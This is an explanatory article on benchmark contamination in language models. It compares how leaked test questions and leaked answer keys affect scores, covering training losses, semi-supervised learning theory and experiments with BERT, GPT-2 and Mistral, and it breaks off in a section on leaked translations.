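# Training on Test Questions Without Answers: How Leaked Questions and Leaked Answer Keys Affect Benchmark Scores

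## What a test item contains and what it means for part of it to leak

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that researchers use to measure and compare AI models. An evaluation program gives each question to a model, checks the response against the answer the benchmark counts as correct, and reports the share the model got right. Researchers use that share to estimate how well the model would do on other questions of the same kind, but the estimate is fair only if the model wasn't trained on the test questions. Large language models often are, because their training data contains trillions of words, many of them from the web, where benchmark authors publish their questions, teachers post exams, and bloggers quote hard questions. Benchmark material in training data is usually called *contamination*.

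A model can be trained on a test's questions alone (*question-only exposure*) or on the questions together with their correct answers (*question-and-answer exposure*). Reports of contaminated benchmarks often omit which kind of exposure occurred, and researchers disagree about whether exposure to questions without answers should count as contamination.

### The parts of an item

One entry in ARC-Easy, a benchmark of school science questions, has a *question* about the best unit for expressing the distance between the Milky Way and other galaxies. It also has four *options* (metre, kilometre, light-year, astronomical unit) and a *gold answer*, the option the benchmark counts as correct, which is the light-year. Benchmark files often store the gold answer as a letter, here C. The whole entry is an *item*, and the gold answers of all the items make up the *answer key*.

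Some items have more parts. Reading-comprehension benchmarks such as SQuAD put a passage before the question, and the model has to find the answer in it. Mathematics items may come with a worked solution as well as a final answer, and leaking one is different from leaking the other. In *MathShikkha* (2026), a study of small models on mathematics problems in Bangla, one set of models learned to produce only the final answer to each problem, and another learned to produce the reasoning steps and then the answer.

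Coding items have no single correct answer. HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, comes with unit tests, which are small programs that run the model's code and check what it does. In SWE-bench, the model must fix real software problems reported on the code-hosting site GitHub. The equivalent of an answer key for such items is a reference solution, which is code known to be correct, together with tests that the model cannot see while it works. Any program that passes the tests counts as correct, so leaked tests reveal what every correct answer must do, and a leaked reference solution reveals one of the many possible answers.

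Information from a coding task's answer key can also help a model that never sees the text of the solution. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), a report on a family of open language models, describes rerunning training tasks that a model had failed, with hints from an "advisor". The advisor could consult the reference solution and the hidden tests but did not reveal the solution. The share of tasks with a successful attempt rose from 54% to 73%. The model would probably have solved some of those tasks on a second try without hints, so the hints probably account for only part of the gain.

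### How a model trains on text

Text enters a language model as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. *Next-token training* goes through a document from left to right. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the training procedure then adjusts the model so that the token that did come next gets a higher probability. For a document of tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$, the procedure minimises the loss

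$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}),$$

where $m_t$ is 1 if token $t$ counts and 0 if it does not.

In *pretraining*, the first and longest stage, the model is trained to predict every token in the text. The K2 Team pretrained four of their six models on 22 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and other material. *Continued pretraining* trains an existing model in the same way on a smaller, selected body of text. Developers use it to strengthen particular skills, and experimenters use it to plant test questions in a model without paying for a full training run.

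*Fine-tuning* typically uses pairs of a prompt and a response, and it often sets $m_t$ to 0 throughout the prompt. In *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), for example, the loss excludes every position in the instructions and the user's message, so the model learns to predict only the assistant's reasoning and final answer. The models in *MathShikkha* were trained with the same kind of mask.

A model pretrained on a document that contains only the Milky Way question is still trained to predict a few dozen tokens, all from the question and its options. A fine-tuning record with the same question and no answer gives the model no tokens to predict, because the mask covers them all. Question-only exposure therefore happens mainly in pretraining and continued pretraining. Fine-tuning on a test question with the mask requires someone to supply an answer, whether the gold one or another.

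Answers can also leak less visibly through reinforcement learning, a further training stage for many models. The model attempts a task, a verifier scores the outcome, and training favours whatever scored well. If the verifier checks attempts at a test question against the gold answer, its scores give the model information about that answer, even though the answer never appears in any training text.

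Next-token training on a question without its answer only adjusts the model to predict the question's own words. People often compare contamination to a student who sees the exam paper a week early, but that comparison fits question-only exposure poorly because the student can look up the answers.

### How questions arrive with and without their answers

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) describes two general ways that benchmark text gets into a web crawl. Either the benchmark's creators took their material from the web, or someone uploaded the benchmark after it was made.

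Leaks by the first route tend to contain inputs without labels, and sometimes only part of the input. In the QNLI benchmark, for example, a model must decide whether an existing Wikipedia sentence contains the answer to a newly written question. Dodge and colleagues found more than half of QNLI's test sentences in C4, a cleaned-up crawl of the web, but fewer than 2% of its questions.

A whole question can also leak without its answer key. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, built a search index over 46 terabytes of web text and looked up items from 24 benchmarks. The Milky Way question appeared on a page from a 2018 crawl, with all four options but no answer. A blogger had quoted a question from GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science, without its answer to show readers how hard it was. A site that records software changes carried the problem description from a SWE-bench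 item but not the fix. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, most matches came from another dataset that reuses the problems with deliberately wrong steps and final answers to test whether models can spot mistakes. Xu and colleagues classify these matches as questions without answers, although a model that trains on them sees wrong answers rather than none.

Test questions also leak through benchmark authors. Dubey (2024) points out in *Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data* that they commonly publish the test texts and hold back the labels, so that researchers can run their own models and send in predictions. Anyone can then train on the published file. It is less certain that crawlers pick up such files. Dodge and colleagues easily found copies of well-known classification benchmarks on GitHub, but when they searched an unfiltered web crawl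 for phrases from those copies, no matching page was the dataset.

A question and its answer can also leak together through ordinary web pages and documents. Xu and colleagues found a finance question from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark of academic and professional subjects, on a web page that printed the correct letter straight after the options. Problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, appeared in the same document as their answers on the site that publishes the competition's papers. A research paper quoted an item about what a hawk is likely to hunt as an example, and wrote the correct option into a full sentence without its letter. Question-and-answer pairs can also enter the training data after pretraining. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists common routes, including fine-tuning datasets that contain benchmark-like questions and answers,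 and developers who deliberately include test items to climb a leaderboard.

Leaked questions on the open web probably appear with their answers more often than without, but the exact proportion is unknown. Xu and colleagues examined items whose text was largely intact in DCLM-baseline, a filtered collection of web pages, and found that 83% had the answer alongside in the benchmark's own form and 11% had no answer. In a raw crawl from January 2025, the shares were 58% and 30%. Li (2023), in *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models*, found that about five in six of the MMLU items that turned up online had their answers with them. Xu and colleagues' method tends to undercount answers, because a language model sorted the matches from snippets that reached only 400 characters either side of the matching text and would miss an answer key at the foot of a long exam page.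 Li's method tends to overcount them, because the search query included the correct answer, which favours pages that contain it.

The distinction between a leaked question and a leaked question-answer pair is also not always clear. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for checking multiple-choice benchmarks, uses one label for pages with the question and its answer, another for pages with the question alone, and a third for pages from which a reader could work out the answer. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that after a developer deletes every copy of a question, fragments of solutions and discussion threads that point to the answer may remain. An answer can also leak without its question. In XSum, a benchmark of news summaries, the gold answer is a sentence about an article, and Dodge and colleagues found a number of those sentences in C4.

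### Which leaks count as contamination

*Test of Time* (2025) uses the simplest definition of contamination, which is overlap between a model's training data and a benchmark. A leaked question meets that definition. *FictionalQA* (2025) defines contamination partly by its effect, as a leak from the test set, or of information about it, that inflates performance. Deciding whether a leaked question counts under this second definition requires more than inspecting the training data. It also requires measuring the *score inflation*, the part of the score that comes from exposure and would vanish on new items of the same kind.

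Most of the argument is about labels. Dodge and colleagues separate *input contamination* from *input-and-label contamination*. If the labels are in the training data, they argue, there is no valid split between training and test, and the test set is unfit for use. When the answer is itself a text, as in summarisation, the model can copy it. They are less critical of leaked inputs, noting that unlabelled text from a benchmark's *training* set is generally harmless for classification and that Gururangan and colleagues recommended it for continued pretraining in 2020. Their worry is about *zero-shot* and *few-shot* tests, where a model gets no worked examples or only a handful. These tests are supposed to show what a model can do with a nearly unfamiliar task, and the task is more familiar if its texts were in the pretraining data. Li makes the same distinction for much the same reasons.

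*NLP Evaluation in trouble* (Sainz, Campos and colleagues, 2023) defines contamination more broadly, as any breach of the control over data that an experiment requires, and distinguishes three types. *Guideline contamination* means the model has seen the instructions given to human annotators. These instructions describe the task in detail, often with examples, and may be public even when the dataset is under licence. *Raw-text contamination* means the model has seen the original texts without their annotations. *Annotation contamination* means it has seen the labels, and if those labels are from the test set, the experiment is void.

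Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, also count text alone as contamination. They define *text contamination* as leakage of a test item's input, and *ground-truth contamination* as leakage of the input together with the prompt and the correct answer. They distinguish the two because developers checking for contamination looked for overlapping strings and tended to overlook whether the answer was present, though its presence seemed likely to matter more. For MMLU, the input text includes the answer options, so a model with text contamination has seen the correct answer, unmarked, in a list of four, which is more than a reader of the GPQA blog post saw.

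Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, define contamination as any leak of information that gives a signal for the correct label of at least one test item. A paraphrase of the answer counts, as does a machine-written answer in place of the gold one. Test inputs by themselves do not count. Training on them is *transductive learning*, an older term for methods that use the unlabelled inputs of the test set on which the model will be scored. Palavalli and colleagues accept that this is likely to raise scores. They think it does so through *domain adaptation*, as training on any text from the same field would. The model gets used to the vocabulary and style of the material without learning which answers are right.

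Benchmarks that measure *perplexity*, which is how well a model predicts a given body of text, are an exception. The text is both the question and the answer, so a model that has trained on it has also trained on the answer key.

Palavalli and colleagues also translate the three types from Sainz and colleagues into their own terms. Raw-text contamination becomes transductive learning, and only annotation contamination is still called contamination. This translation does not quite fit MultiCoNER 2, one of Sainz and colleagues' examples of raw-text contamination. In this benchmark, models mark the names of people, places and things, and the annotations come from links in Wikipedia. A model trained on the original pages with their link markup has been shown where many of the names begin and end, which is part of the correct answer. That markup is a signal for the label, so training on it should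 count as contamination under Palavalli and colleagues' own definition.

In practice, searches of training data mostly count leaked questions. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) counts an item as contaminated when all its input fields appear in one document, with or without the label. Xu and colleagues search for the question because the answer may be a single letter or number, which would match almost any text. A published contamination rate is therefore usually the share of test questions that leaked, and a further check is needed to find how many leaked with their answers.

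### A benchmark that invited training on its questions

The permissive view has been official policy for at least one benchmark. Alex, Lifland and colleagues (2021) encouraged entrants to *RAFT* to pretrain on its unlabelled test texts. The benchmark has 11 text-classification tasks of the kind that people give to research assistants. For each task, they released 50 labelled examples and a test set of up to 5,000 texts, and kept the test labels private.

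Their reason was that such work is done this way outside a benchmark. One of the tasks is to sort institutions that have published at semiconductor conferences into universities, companies and research institutes. Someone doing this job has the whole list of institutions from the start and lacks only the labels, so it is legitimate for a method to use the list.

This argument is good for RAFT, where the test set stands for the actual job. It is weaker for a benchmark like MMLU, whose questions matter only as a sample of all the questions a model might face, because the model will not have trained on the others beforehand. Defending question-only exposure on such a benchmark requires a claim that experiments can check, made by Palavalli and colleagues, that test questions help no more than other text of the same kind would.

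Opinion was divided before anyone ran these experiments. Dubey quotes a standard statistics textbook by Hastie and colleagues, which says that screening data without looking at the class labels gives no unfair advantage. The passage offers no evidence or reference. But Gururangan and colleagues, who recommended pretraining on unlabelled training text, set aside a rival's higher score on a film-review benchmark, noting that the rival had trained word representations on the test set. Dubey also reports that the team behind Gemma 2, a Google language model, deliberately pretrained it on prompts from the LMSYS benchmark.

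RAFT's policy also depended on entrants not obtaining the test labels, and it relied largely on trust for this. Alex and colleagues allowed entrants to retrieve information from the web, and they excluded a candidate dataset of politicians' statements labeled for truthfulness because a search of a single fact-checking site would have answered every item. Yet they reported that the test labels for nine of the 11 tasks were publicly available somewhere, and wrote that finding them was "non-trivial and discouraged".

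## What predicting a question can teach a model about its answer

A language model works out the probability of a document by multiplying together the probability of each token given the tokens before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and for a benchmark item the sum splits where the question ends and the answer begins:

$$\log p(q, a) = \log p(q) + \log p(a \mid q)$$

Here $q$ is the question, including any answer options, and $a$ is the gold answer. The question term, $\log p(q)$, measures how well the model predicts the words of the question. The answer term, $\log p(a \mid q)$, measures how well it predicts the answer given the question. A benchmark score depends only on the answer term, because the evaluation program supplies the question. Question-only exposure trains only the question term.

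The two terms usually differ greatly in size. The loss on a token, in bits, is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to that token, so a token with a probability of one in eight has a loss of 3 bits. Suppose a question is 60 tokens long and the loss is 3 bits per token, for a total of 180 bits. If the model gives four answer options equal probability, the loss on the answer is 2 bits, about 1% of the total. A model could memorize the question, cutting the 180 bits to almost nothing, and still give all four options equal probability.

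The same arithmetic shows that a small leak can reveal an entire answer key. MMLU has about 14,000 questions with four options each, so its key amounts to at most 28,000 bits, or 3.5 kilobytes, the size of a page or two of plain text.

### Which tokens the model learns from

Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, write the training loss with one weight for the prompt and another for the response. With a question as the prompt and its answer as the response, the loss for one item is

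$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\left[\lambda_p \log p(q) + \lambda_r \log p(a \mid q)\right],$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens whose weight isn't zero. Pretraining on a question and its answer sets both weights to 1. Fine-tuning with the usual mask sets $\lambda_p$ to 0 and $\lambda_r$ to 1. Question-only exposure in pretraining is equivalent to setting $\lambda_p$ to 1 and $\lambda_r$ to 0. For the 60-token question with a one-token answer, this gives four cases:

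| Training | Tokens that count | Bits to learn about the question | Bits to learn about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, question only | 60 | 180 | 0 |
| Pretraining, question and answer | 61 | 180 | 2 |
| Masked fine-tuning, question and answer | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Masked fine-tuning, question only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mask makes each training step adjust the model only to predict the answer. Without it, the answer is one token out of 61, so most of the adjustment goes towards predicting the question. The model can learn the same things about the answer either way, but it probably needs fewer passes to learn the answer from a leaked pair during fine-tuning, which uses the mask, than during pretraining.

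Some developers have reason not to mask the prompt completely. *Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Huerta-Enochian and Ko, 2024) found that when the training responses were short, a small weight on the prompt, between 0.01 and 0.5, gave better results on multiple-choice and short-answer benchmarks. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found that training on prompts helped most when long instructions came with brief outputs, as in a test question with a one-letter answer. A developer who leaves the prompt unmasked trains on the question text during fine-tuning too, so the model can learn from a leaked question even without its answer.

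### How many points leaked answers add

A simple model shows how leaked answers raise a score. Suppose that a share $c$ of the items leaked with their answers, that the model recalls the answers to a share $r$ of those, and that its accuracy without any leak would be $p$. On the items that didn't leak, it scores $p$. On the leaked items, it gets the recalled ones right and scores $p$ on the rest. Its overall score is

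$$(1-c)\,p + c\,[\,r + (1-r)\,p\,] = p + c \times r \times (1-p),$$

so the score inflation is $c \times r \times (1-p)$. With $c = 0.3$, $r = 0.5$ and $p = 0.6$, the inflation is 0.06, and a model that deserves 60% reports 66%. The factor $(1-p)$ is there because recall only helps on items the model would otherwise have got wrong.

The formula assumes that a recalled answer is always correct. *Are Exam Questions Known in Advance?*, a paper on cheating in human exams, similarly assumes that people who have seen an item beforehand nearly always get it right, whatever their ability. The factor $(1-p)$ also has a counterpart in human exams. *Item pre-knowledge true prevalence in clinical anatomy*, a study of medical students' exams, notes that weak students gain more from seeing questions in advance than strong students do.

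The formula also assumes that leaked items are as hard as the others, and that the model is equally likely to recall an answer whether or not it would have got the item right anyway. The second assumption is doubtful, since a model may more easily memorise an answer to which it already gave a fairly high probability. If so, the formula overstates the inflation, and $r$ should be the recall rate among the items the model would otherwise have missed. Finally, the formula assumes that leaked answers don't improve the model's performance on other items, and that questions leaked without answers don't raise the score.

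Under these assumptions, the inflation equals a quantity that developers already estimate. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) defines *estimated performance gain* as a model's score on the whole benchmark minus its score on the part that looks clean. The model scores $p$ on the clean part, so the difference is $c \times r \times (1-p)$. In practice, the leaked items may be easier or harder than the rest, which also affects the difference.

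Meta used this measure in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It estimated that 52% of Natural Questions, a benchmark built from real search queries, was contaminated, with virtually no effect on the score. If all those items had leaked with their answers, a model with a clean accuracy of 40% that recalled half the answers would have gained about 16 points. So either the model recalled very few answers, or much of the matching text didn't include the answer. Meta looked for overlapping runs of eight tokens, which can match a question whether or not its answer is nearby. For two other benchmarks, PiQA and HellaSwag, the estimated contamination and gain were both high.

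### Why training on questions can still change answers

A model uses the same weights for the question term and the answer term, so any adjustment that improves its predictions of questions also changes its answers. It is therefore not safe to assume that leaked questions add nothing.

When Chatterjee and colleagues fine-tuned models with a loss computed only on responses, the models got worse at predicting the prompts. Training only on prompts also affected how the models answered. With 150,000 examples from a large and varied instruction dataset, it improved their scores on four of five benchmarks, including MMLU. With two smaller datasets, it mainly helped on a test of following instructions. The aim was to teach models to follow instructions, not to simulate a leak of test questions, so the gains seem to come from general practice with instructions.

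Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*, work out when a step of training on a question makes its answer more likely. Training moves the weights $\theta$ a small distance $\eta$ in the direction that most increases $\log p(q)$. To a first approximation, the effect on the answer is

$$\log p_{\theta'}(a \mid q) \approx \log p_{\theta}(a \mid q) + \eta \, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(q) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(a \mid q),$$

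where $\theta'$ is the new set of weights and each gradient $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction in which a change of weights raises that term fastest. If the two directions broadly agree, their product is positive and the answer becomes more likely. If they are at right angles, nothing happens to the answer, and if they conflict, it becomes less likely.

Hu and colleagues measured the product on a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, using 400 batches of 50 question-answer pairs from specialist fields such as medicine and finance. It was zero or positive for 98.75% of the batches. This is good evidence that training on questions tends to make their answers more likely, but weak evidence of score inflation. A multiple-choice score rises only if the right option gains more than the wrong ones, and Hu and colleagues measured only right answers. The batches also mix the effects of different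 questions. The percentage is exactly 395 out of 400, which suggests that the gradients cover a whole batch. If so, each product contains 50 terms that match a question with its own answer and 2,450 that match a question with another question's answer, so most of the agreement could come from domain adaptation.

They also trained models on the test questions of several benchmarks, without answers, and scored them on the same questions. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model rose from 76.1% to 80.7% on GSM8K. Across four models, the gains on that benchmark ranged from about half a point to 13 points. They did not train a comparison model on similar questions from outside the test (an *in-domain control*), so the gains could reflect domain adaptation, score inflation, or both.

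In one variant of the experiment, the model updated its weights only once every 100 questions as it worked through the test, so it probably answered most questions before training on them. It still beat the original model in all four specialist fields, which suggests that at least some of the benefit came from training on other questions in the same field. The gains were much smaller than in the main experiment in three fields and larger in the fourth, agriculture. But the two versions are hard to compare because the model trained on far fewer questions in the variant.

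### When inputs carry information about labels

Shared weights explain how training on questions can change a model's answers, but not why the answers would improve. They can improve only if the questions contain some information about how to answer them. Researchers have studied this problem for decades as *semi-supervised learning*, in which a model learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones.

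Mey and Loog (2019), in *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization*, a survey of the theory, describe a case where unlabelled examples are useless. Suppose that one set of parameters, $\mu$, determines which inputs $x$ occur, another set, $\theta$, determines the label $y$ for each input, and the two sets have nothing to do with each other. After seeing some data, a learner's beliefs about them are

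$$p(\mu, \theta \mid \text{data}) \propto \Big[p(\mu)\prod_{\text{all inputs}} p(x \mid \mu)\Big] \times \Big[p(\theta)\prod_{\text{labelled}} p(y \mid x, \theta)\Big].$$

Unlabelled inputs appear only in the bracket for $\mu$, so no number of them would change the learner's beliefs about $\theta$.

Whether unlabeled inputs help a model predict labels may depend on which causes the other. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues argue in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) that a process that turns causes into effects normally carries no information about which causes it will receive. More inputs therefore reveal nothing about how to label them when the input causes the label (*causal learning*), but they can help when the label causes the input (*anticausal learning*). In their handwriting example, someone decides to write a 7, and that decision produces the image. Images of 7s therefore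 tend to resemble each other, so a learner can find the groups without labels and then needs only a few labels to name them.

They tested the idea on published results for predicting numerical quantities. Adding unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven anticausal datasets (p = 0.016) and made little difference on nine causal ones (p = 0.65). Both groups are small, and the researchers themselves decided which datasets were causal.

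Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, applied the same idea to language. In their view, a task's causal direction depends on which part of each example came first. SQuAD is anticausal, because its annotators started from an informative passage and wrote questions to fit it. Natural Questions is causal, because people typed the queries first and annotators found answers later. In published studies, unlabelled text improved results by an average of 1.70 points on 50 anticausal tasks and 0.04 points on 55 causal ones (p = 0.011). Results on the causal tasks had a standard deviation of 4.23 points, so unlabelled text may still have made a difference on some of them. Jin and colleagues warn that selection bias may affect the comparison, and that a third factor may influence both inputs and labels.

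By this reasoning, seeing the questions without answers should help a model more on a benchmark whose writers chose a fact and wrote a question around it than on one whose writers wrote a problem and then solved it. Many exam questions are probably written the first way, and many mathematics problems the second.

However, the argument is about the distribution of questions, so other questions from that distribution would be as informative as the test questions. Even on an anticausal benchmark, therefore, the theory predicts domain adaptation and gives no particular reason to expect score inflation.

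This reassurance has two gaps. Schölkopf and colleagues caution that methods which train on the test inputs might gain from them whichever way the causation runs. Mey and Loog point out that unlabelled inputs can reduce a model's overall error even when they carry no information about the labelling rule. Overall error is an average over the inputs that occur, so a model that can't fit every possible input does better by fitting well on those. When the exact test questions are available, training can focus on fitting well there.

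### The textbook rule and its exceptions

When Hastie and colleagues permit screening without labels, they are describing a specific procedure. A researcher with 50 samples keeps the 1,000 variables that vary most across all of them before setting some samples aside to test a model.

Moscovich and Rosset (2019), in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*, show that such preprocessing can bias the result in either direction. In a simulation close to the textbook's example, they selected the most variable features across all the data and then fitted a linear regression. The models did worse on the held-out test samples than on new data, so the test underestimated their performance. The selection step tends to pick features in which a test sample happens to have an extreme value. That value multiplies any error in the fitted coefficient, which makes the test sample harder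 to predict than a new one.

Grouping rare categories, another common step, can make a test too optimistic. Suppose a model predicts a number for each category, and the researcher lumps together categories that occur only once in the data before setting aside one sample for testing. The test sample counts toward its category's total, so its category needs only one appearance among the training samples to avoid being lumped, while a new sample's category needs two appearances in the existing data. The test sample is therefore more likely to get a prediction specific to its category.

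With $n$ training samples, $C$ equally common categories and no noise, test error is too low by about $(n/C)\,e^{-n/C}$. When $n = C$, the bias is about 0.37, on a scale where ignoring the categories gives an error of 1. With more noise or a larger test set, the bias can change sign.

These results refute the textbook claim as a general rule, but they don't show that leaked questions inflate language model scores. In most of Moscovich and Rosset's examples, the bias disappears as the number of samples grows, and language models train on enormous amounts of text. The rare-category effect seems more plausible for language models, because even a huge corpus contains terms that hardly ever occur. A model trained on a leaked question that names an obscure drug may handle that question slightly better than one about an equally obscure drug that never appeared in its training data. Dubey has tested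 the textbook claim directly on language models.

Moscovich and Rosset also constructed an extreme case in which more data doesn't help. The preprocessing leaves every input it was fitted on unchanged and replaces any other input with a fixed value. If the test inputs were included in the fitting, a model can be perfect on them and useless on everything else, even though no labels leaked. The example is artificial, but it rules out any guarantee that covers all label-free methods.

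### Questions that give away answers

The text of a question sometimes contains clues to its answer. In a multiple-choice item, the right option may be longer or more carefully qualified than the others. Researchers check for such clues by giving models the options without the question. But a model can use these clues during the test whether or not the item leaked. Training on the leaked items helps only if it teaches the model the question writers' habits, which the model could also learn from other questions by the same writers.

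The passage in a reading-comprehension item contains the answer, but the answer isn't labeled. Evaluations normally supply the passage, so having trained on it should help little. Training on it matters much more if the evaluation omits the passage and the model must answer from memory, because the training data then included the fact the model needs.

One item can also contain the answer to another. Suppose that the benchmark with the Milky Way question had another item that began, "The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light-years away." Evaluation programs usually present items one at a time, so only a model that had trained on both items could use the second to answer the first. This would inflate its score even without leaked answers. Training on other text from the same field would have the same effect only if that text happened to state the same facts.

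In benchmarks scored by perplexity, where the text is its own answer key, all 180 bits of a 60-token text count towards the score.

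## Experiments that compare leaked questions with leaked question-answer pairs

The most direct way to measure how leaked questions affect a score is to train a model on them deliberately. A complete experiment would train four versions of a model: one on clean data, one on similar text from outside the test, one on the test questions, and one on the questions with their gold answers. None of the three main studies includes all four. Dubey left out the version with answers, and Jiang and colleagues left out the version with similar text. *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues, 2025) also left out the version with similar text, but it evaluated its models on a newer test that had not leaked.

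The two studies from 2024 used small or old models. Dubey used BERT (2018), GPT-2 (2019) and Mistral 7B (2023), and Jiang and colleagues used GPT-2. Kocyigit and colleagues trained their own models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

### Test texts against similar texts

Dubey took 25 text-classification tasks, such as sorting news stories by topic and spotting spam. For each task, Dubey drew three separate samples: between 50 and 500 test texts, an equal number of extra texts from the same dataset, and 50 or 100 labelled examples. One version of each model learned the task from the labelled examples alone and scored $\text{acc}_{\text{base}}$. Another trained on the extra texts first ($\text{acc}_{\text{extra}}$), and another trained on the test texts first, without their labels ($\text{acc}_{\text{test}}$). All of them then learned from the same labelled examples and took the same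 test. The total gain from training on test texts therefore splits into two parts:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{test}} - \text{acc}_{\text{base}} = (\text{acc}_{\text{extra}} - \text{acc}_{\text{base}}) + (\text{acc}_{\text{test}} - \text{acc}_{\text{extra}})$$

The left bracket measures domain adaptation, and the right bracket measures score inflation.

Dubey ran this comparison with BERT and GPT-2, using four test sizes and two labelled-set sizes, for 16 combinations in total. Training on similar text raised average accuracy by 2.2 to 6.3 points. Using the test texts instead changed it by −0.39 to +0.48 points. The change was positive in seven combinations and negative in nine, and averaged less than a hundredth of a point.

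Dubey looked at the tasks separately because an average over 25 tasks could hide inflation on a few of them. Jin and colleagues' work on causal direction gives a reason to expect this, since unlabelled text seems to help more on some kinds of task than on others. Averaged over all the combinations, test texts helped on 12 tasks and hurt on 13, always by less than a point. A few tasks showed a bias of 3 points or more in some combination, always with BERT and with no consistent pattern across sample sizes. The bias was close to zero at every test size, so it didn't shrink as the test grew, whereas it did in most of Moscovich and Rosset's examples.

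Training longer on the texts did not improve classification. When Dubey gave GPT-2 a second pass over them, its loss on the texts fell by 20% on average, but it became a worse classifier than a model with no extra training. The drop in performance was the same whether the model had overtrained on the test texts or on similar ones. This fits the earlier split between the question term and the answer term.

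In another variant, Dubey trained Mistral 7B on complete prompts and then tested it without labelled examples. Each prompt contained an instruction, the list of possible classes and an unlabelled text. Training on prompts from the test led to no higher scores than training on other prompts for the same task. The result was the same when Dubey joined several texts into one long sequence, as developers often do in pretraining. Mistral's original training data may have included some of these datasets, which would have made any effect harder to see.

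Dubey could detect such small differences only by repeating the experiment with new samples, between 20 and 100 times per task, which took 81,000 fine-tuned models in total. To see what a normal benchmark with a single data split would have shown, Dubey redid the analysis 500 times, each time keeping one random sample per task. In 47% of these reruns, test texts appeared to have a significant effect, sometimes helpful and sometimes harmful. The threshold for a significant effect was a change of about 4% in the odds of a correct answer, or one percentage point for a model that gets half the items right. Neighbouring entries on the RAFT leaderboard differ by about 3% in the odds. With Mistral, half the reruns gave an apparent effect at least twice the threshold. A researcher with one sample per task could therefore have reported that leaked texts raise scores or that they lower them.

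Dubey's results support RAFT's policy, but some comparisons between models are still unfair. A model trained on a benchmark's texts has an advantage of about 4 points over a rival trained on nothing similar. Dubey points out that this advantage is misleading if people use the benchmark to predict how the models will do on other work to which the domain adaptation doesn't carry over.

### Leaking tests into GPT-2's pretraining

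Jiang and colleagues put the test material into pretraining, whereas Dubey's models were trained on test texts only after their main pretraining. They trained the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens. The training data for the clean version contained none of the test material, the data for a second version included the input texts, and the data for a third included each text followed by the evaluation prompt and the gold answer. They trained each version three times with different random seeds.

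On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, Jiang and colleagues measured F1, which gives partial credit for answers that share words with the gold answer. The clean model scored 9.07, the model with leaked texts 9.78, and the model with leaked answers 11.45. On news summarisation, ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with the gold summary, rose from 24.8 to 26.8 with texts and to 28.8 with answers. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Means Overestimation?*, object that Jiang and colleagues did no significance tests on their three runs. On SQuAD, at least, the gain from texts is several times the spread between runs, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

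The order was reversed on SST-2, where the model decides whether a film review is positive or negative. Accuracy was 48.3% for the clean model, 54.9% with leaked texts and 51.0% with leaked answers. Jiang and colleagues suggest that classification depends mainly on understanding the text, and that the added prompts and labels may have acted as noise.

A simpler explanation is that none of these models could do the task. Positive reviews make up 55.8% of the items, so a model that always answers "positive" would beat all three. Most of the differences could come from how often each model answered "positive". The models' ranking also depends on the prompt. In a breakdown by prompt, which probably covers only one of the three runs, the model with leaked answers beat the model with leaked texts on seven of the ten prompts and averaged 52.0% against 49.8%. SST-2 is therefore poor evidence that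 labels add nothing to leaked texts.

The MMLU results are no more informative, because all three versions scored below the 25% expected from random guessing, at 22.9%, 23.0% and 23.1%. When the same researchers put 60 copies of the questions and answers into the training data of a GPT-2 six times larger, it reached only 23.9%. An experiment can show that leaked questions are harmless only if leaked answers would have made a visible difference, and here they didn't. AG News, a news classification benchmark, has the same limitation, since neither texts nor answers helped much. Jiang and colleagues think the training data may already have contained AG News material.

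They also varied the number of copies from one to 20. Scores on SST-2, MMLU and SQuAD tended to rise at first and fall after about ten copies, sometimes to below the clean model's level. Adding copies therefore does not always inflate scores further, at least in a model this small.

The gains from texts on SQuAD and news summaries could be score inflation or domain adaptation. A model pretrained on a small general corpus would probably get better at summarising news if it read thousands of other news articles, and better at SQuAD if it read other Wikipedia passages. In Dubey's experiments, similar text accounted for essentially the whole gain. Jiang and colleagues didn't train a version on similar text, so we can't tell from their results how much of the 0.7-point gain on SQuAD would have remained on new items.

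The larger gain from answers has a similar problem. The version with answers was also trained on the evaluation prompts, so it could learn the format of the task as well as the answers to particular items. For SQuAD, the version without answers may have been trained only on the passages and not the questions, since Jiang and colleagues describe the leaked text as the raw input and the prompt as something asked about it.

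### Leaked translations

In a translation test, the question is the sentence to translate (the *source*), and the gold answer is the reference translation (the *target*). Kocyigit and colleagues leaked the sources alone, the targets alone, or both together in the test's prompt format. They added one, ten or 100 copies to the training data, either after 30%, 60% or 90% of training or spread evenly between 30% and 90%.

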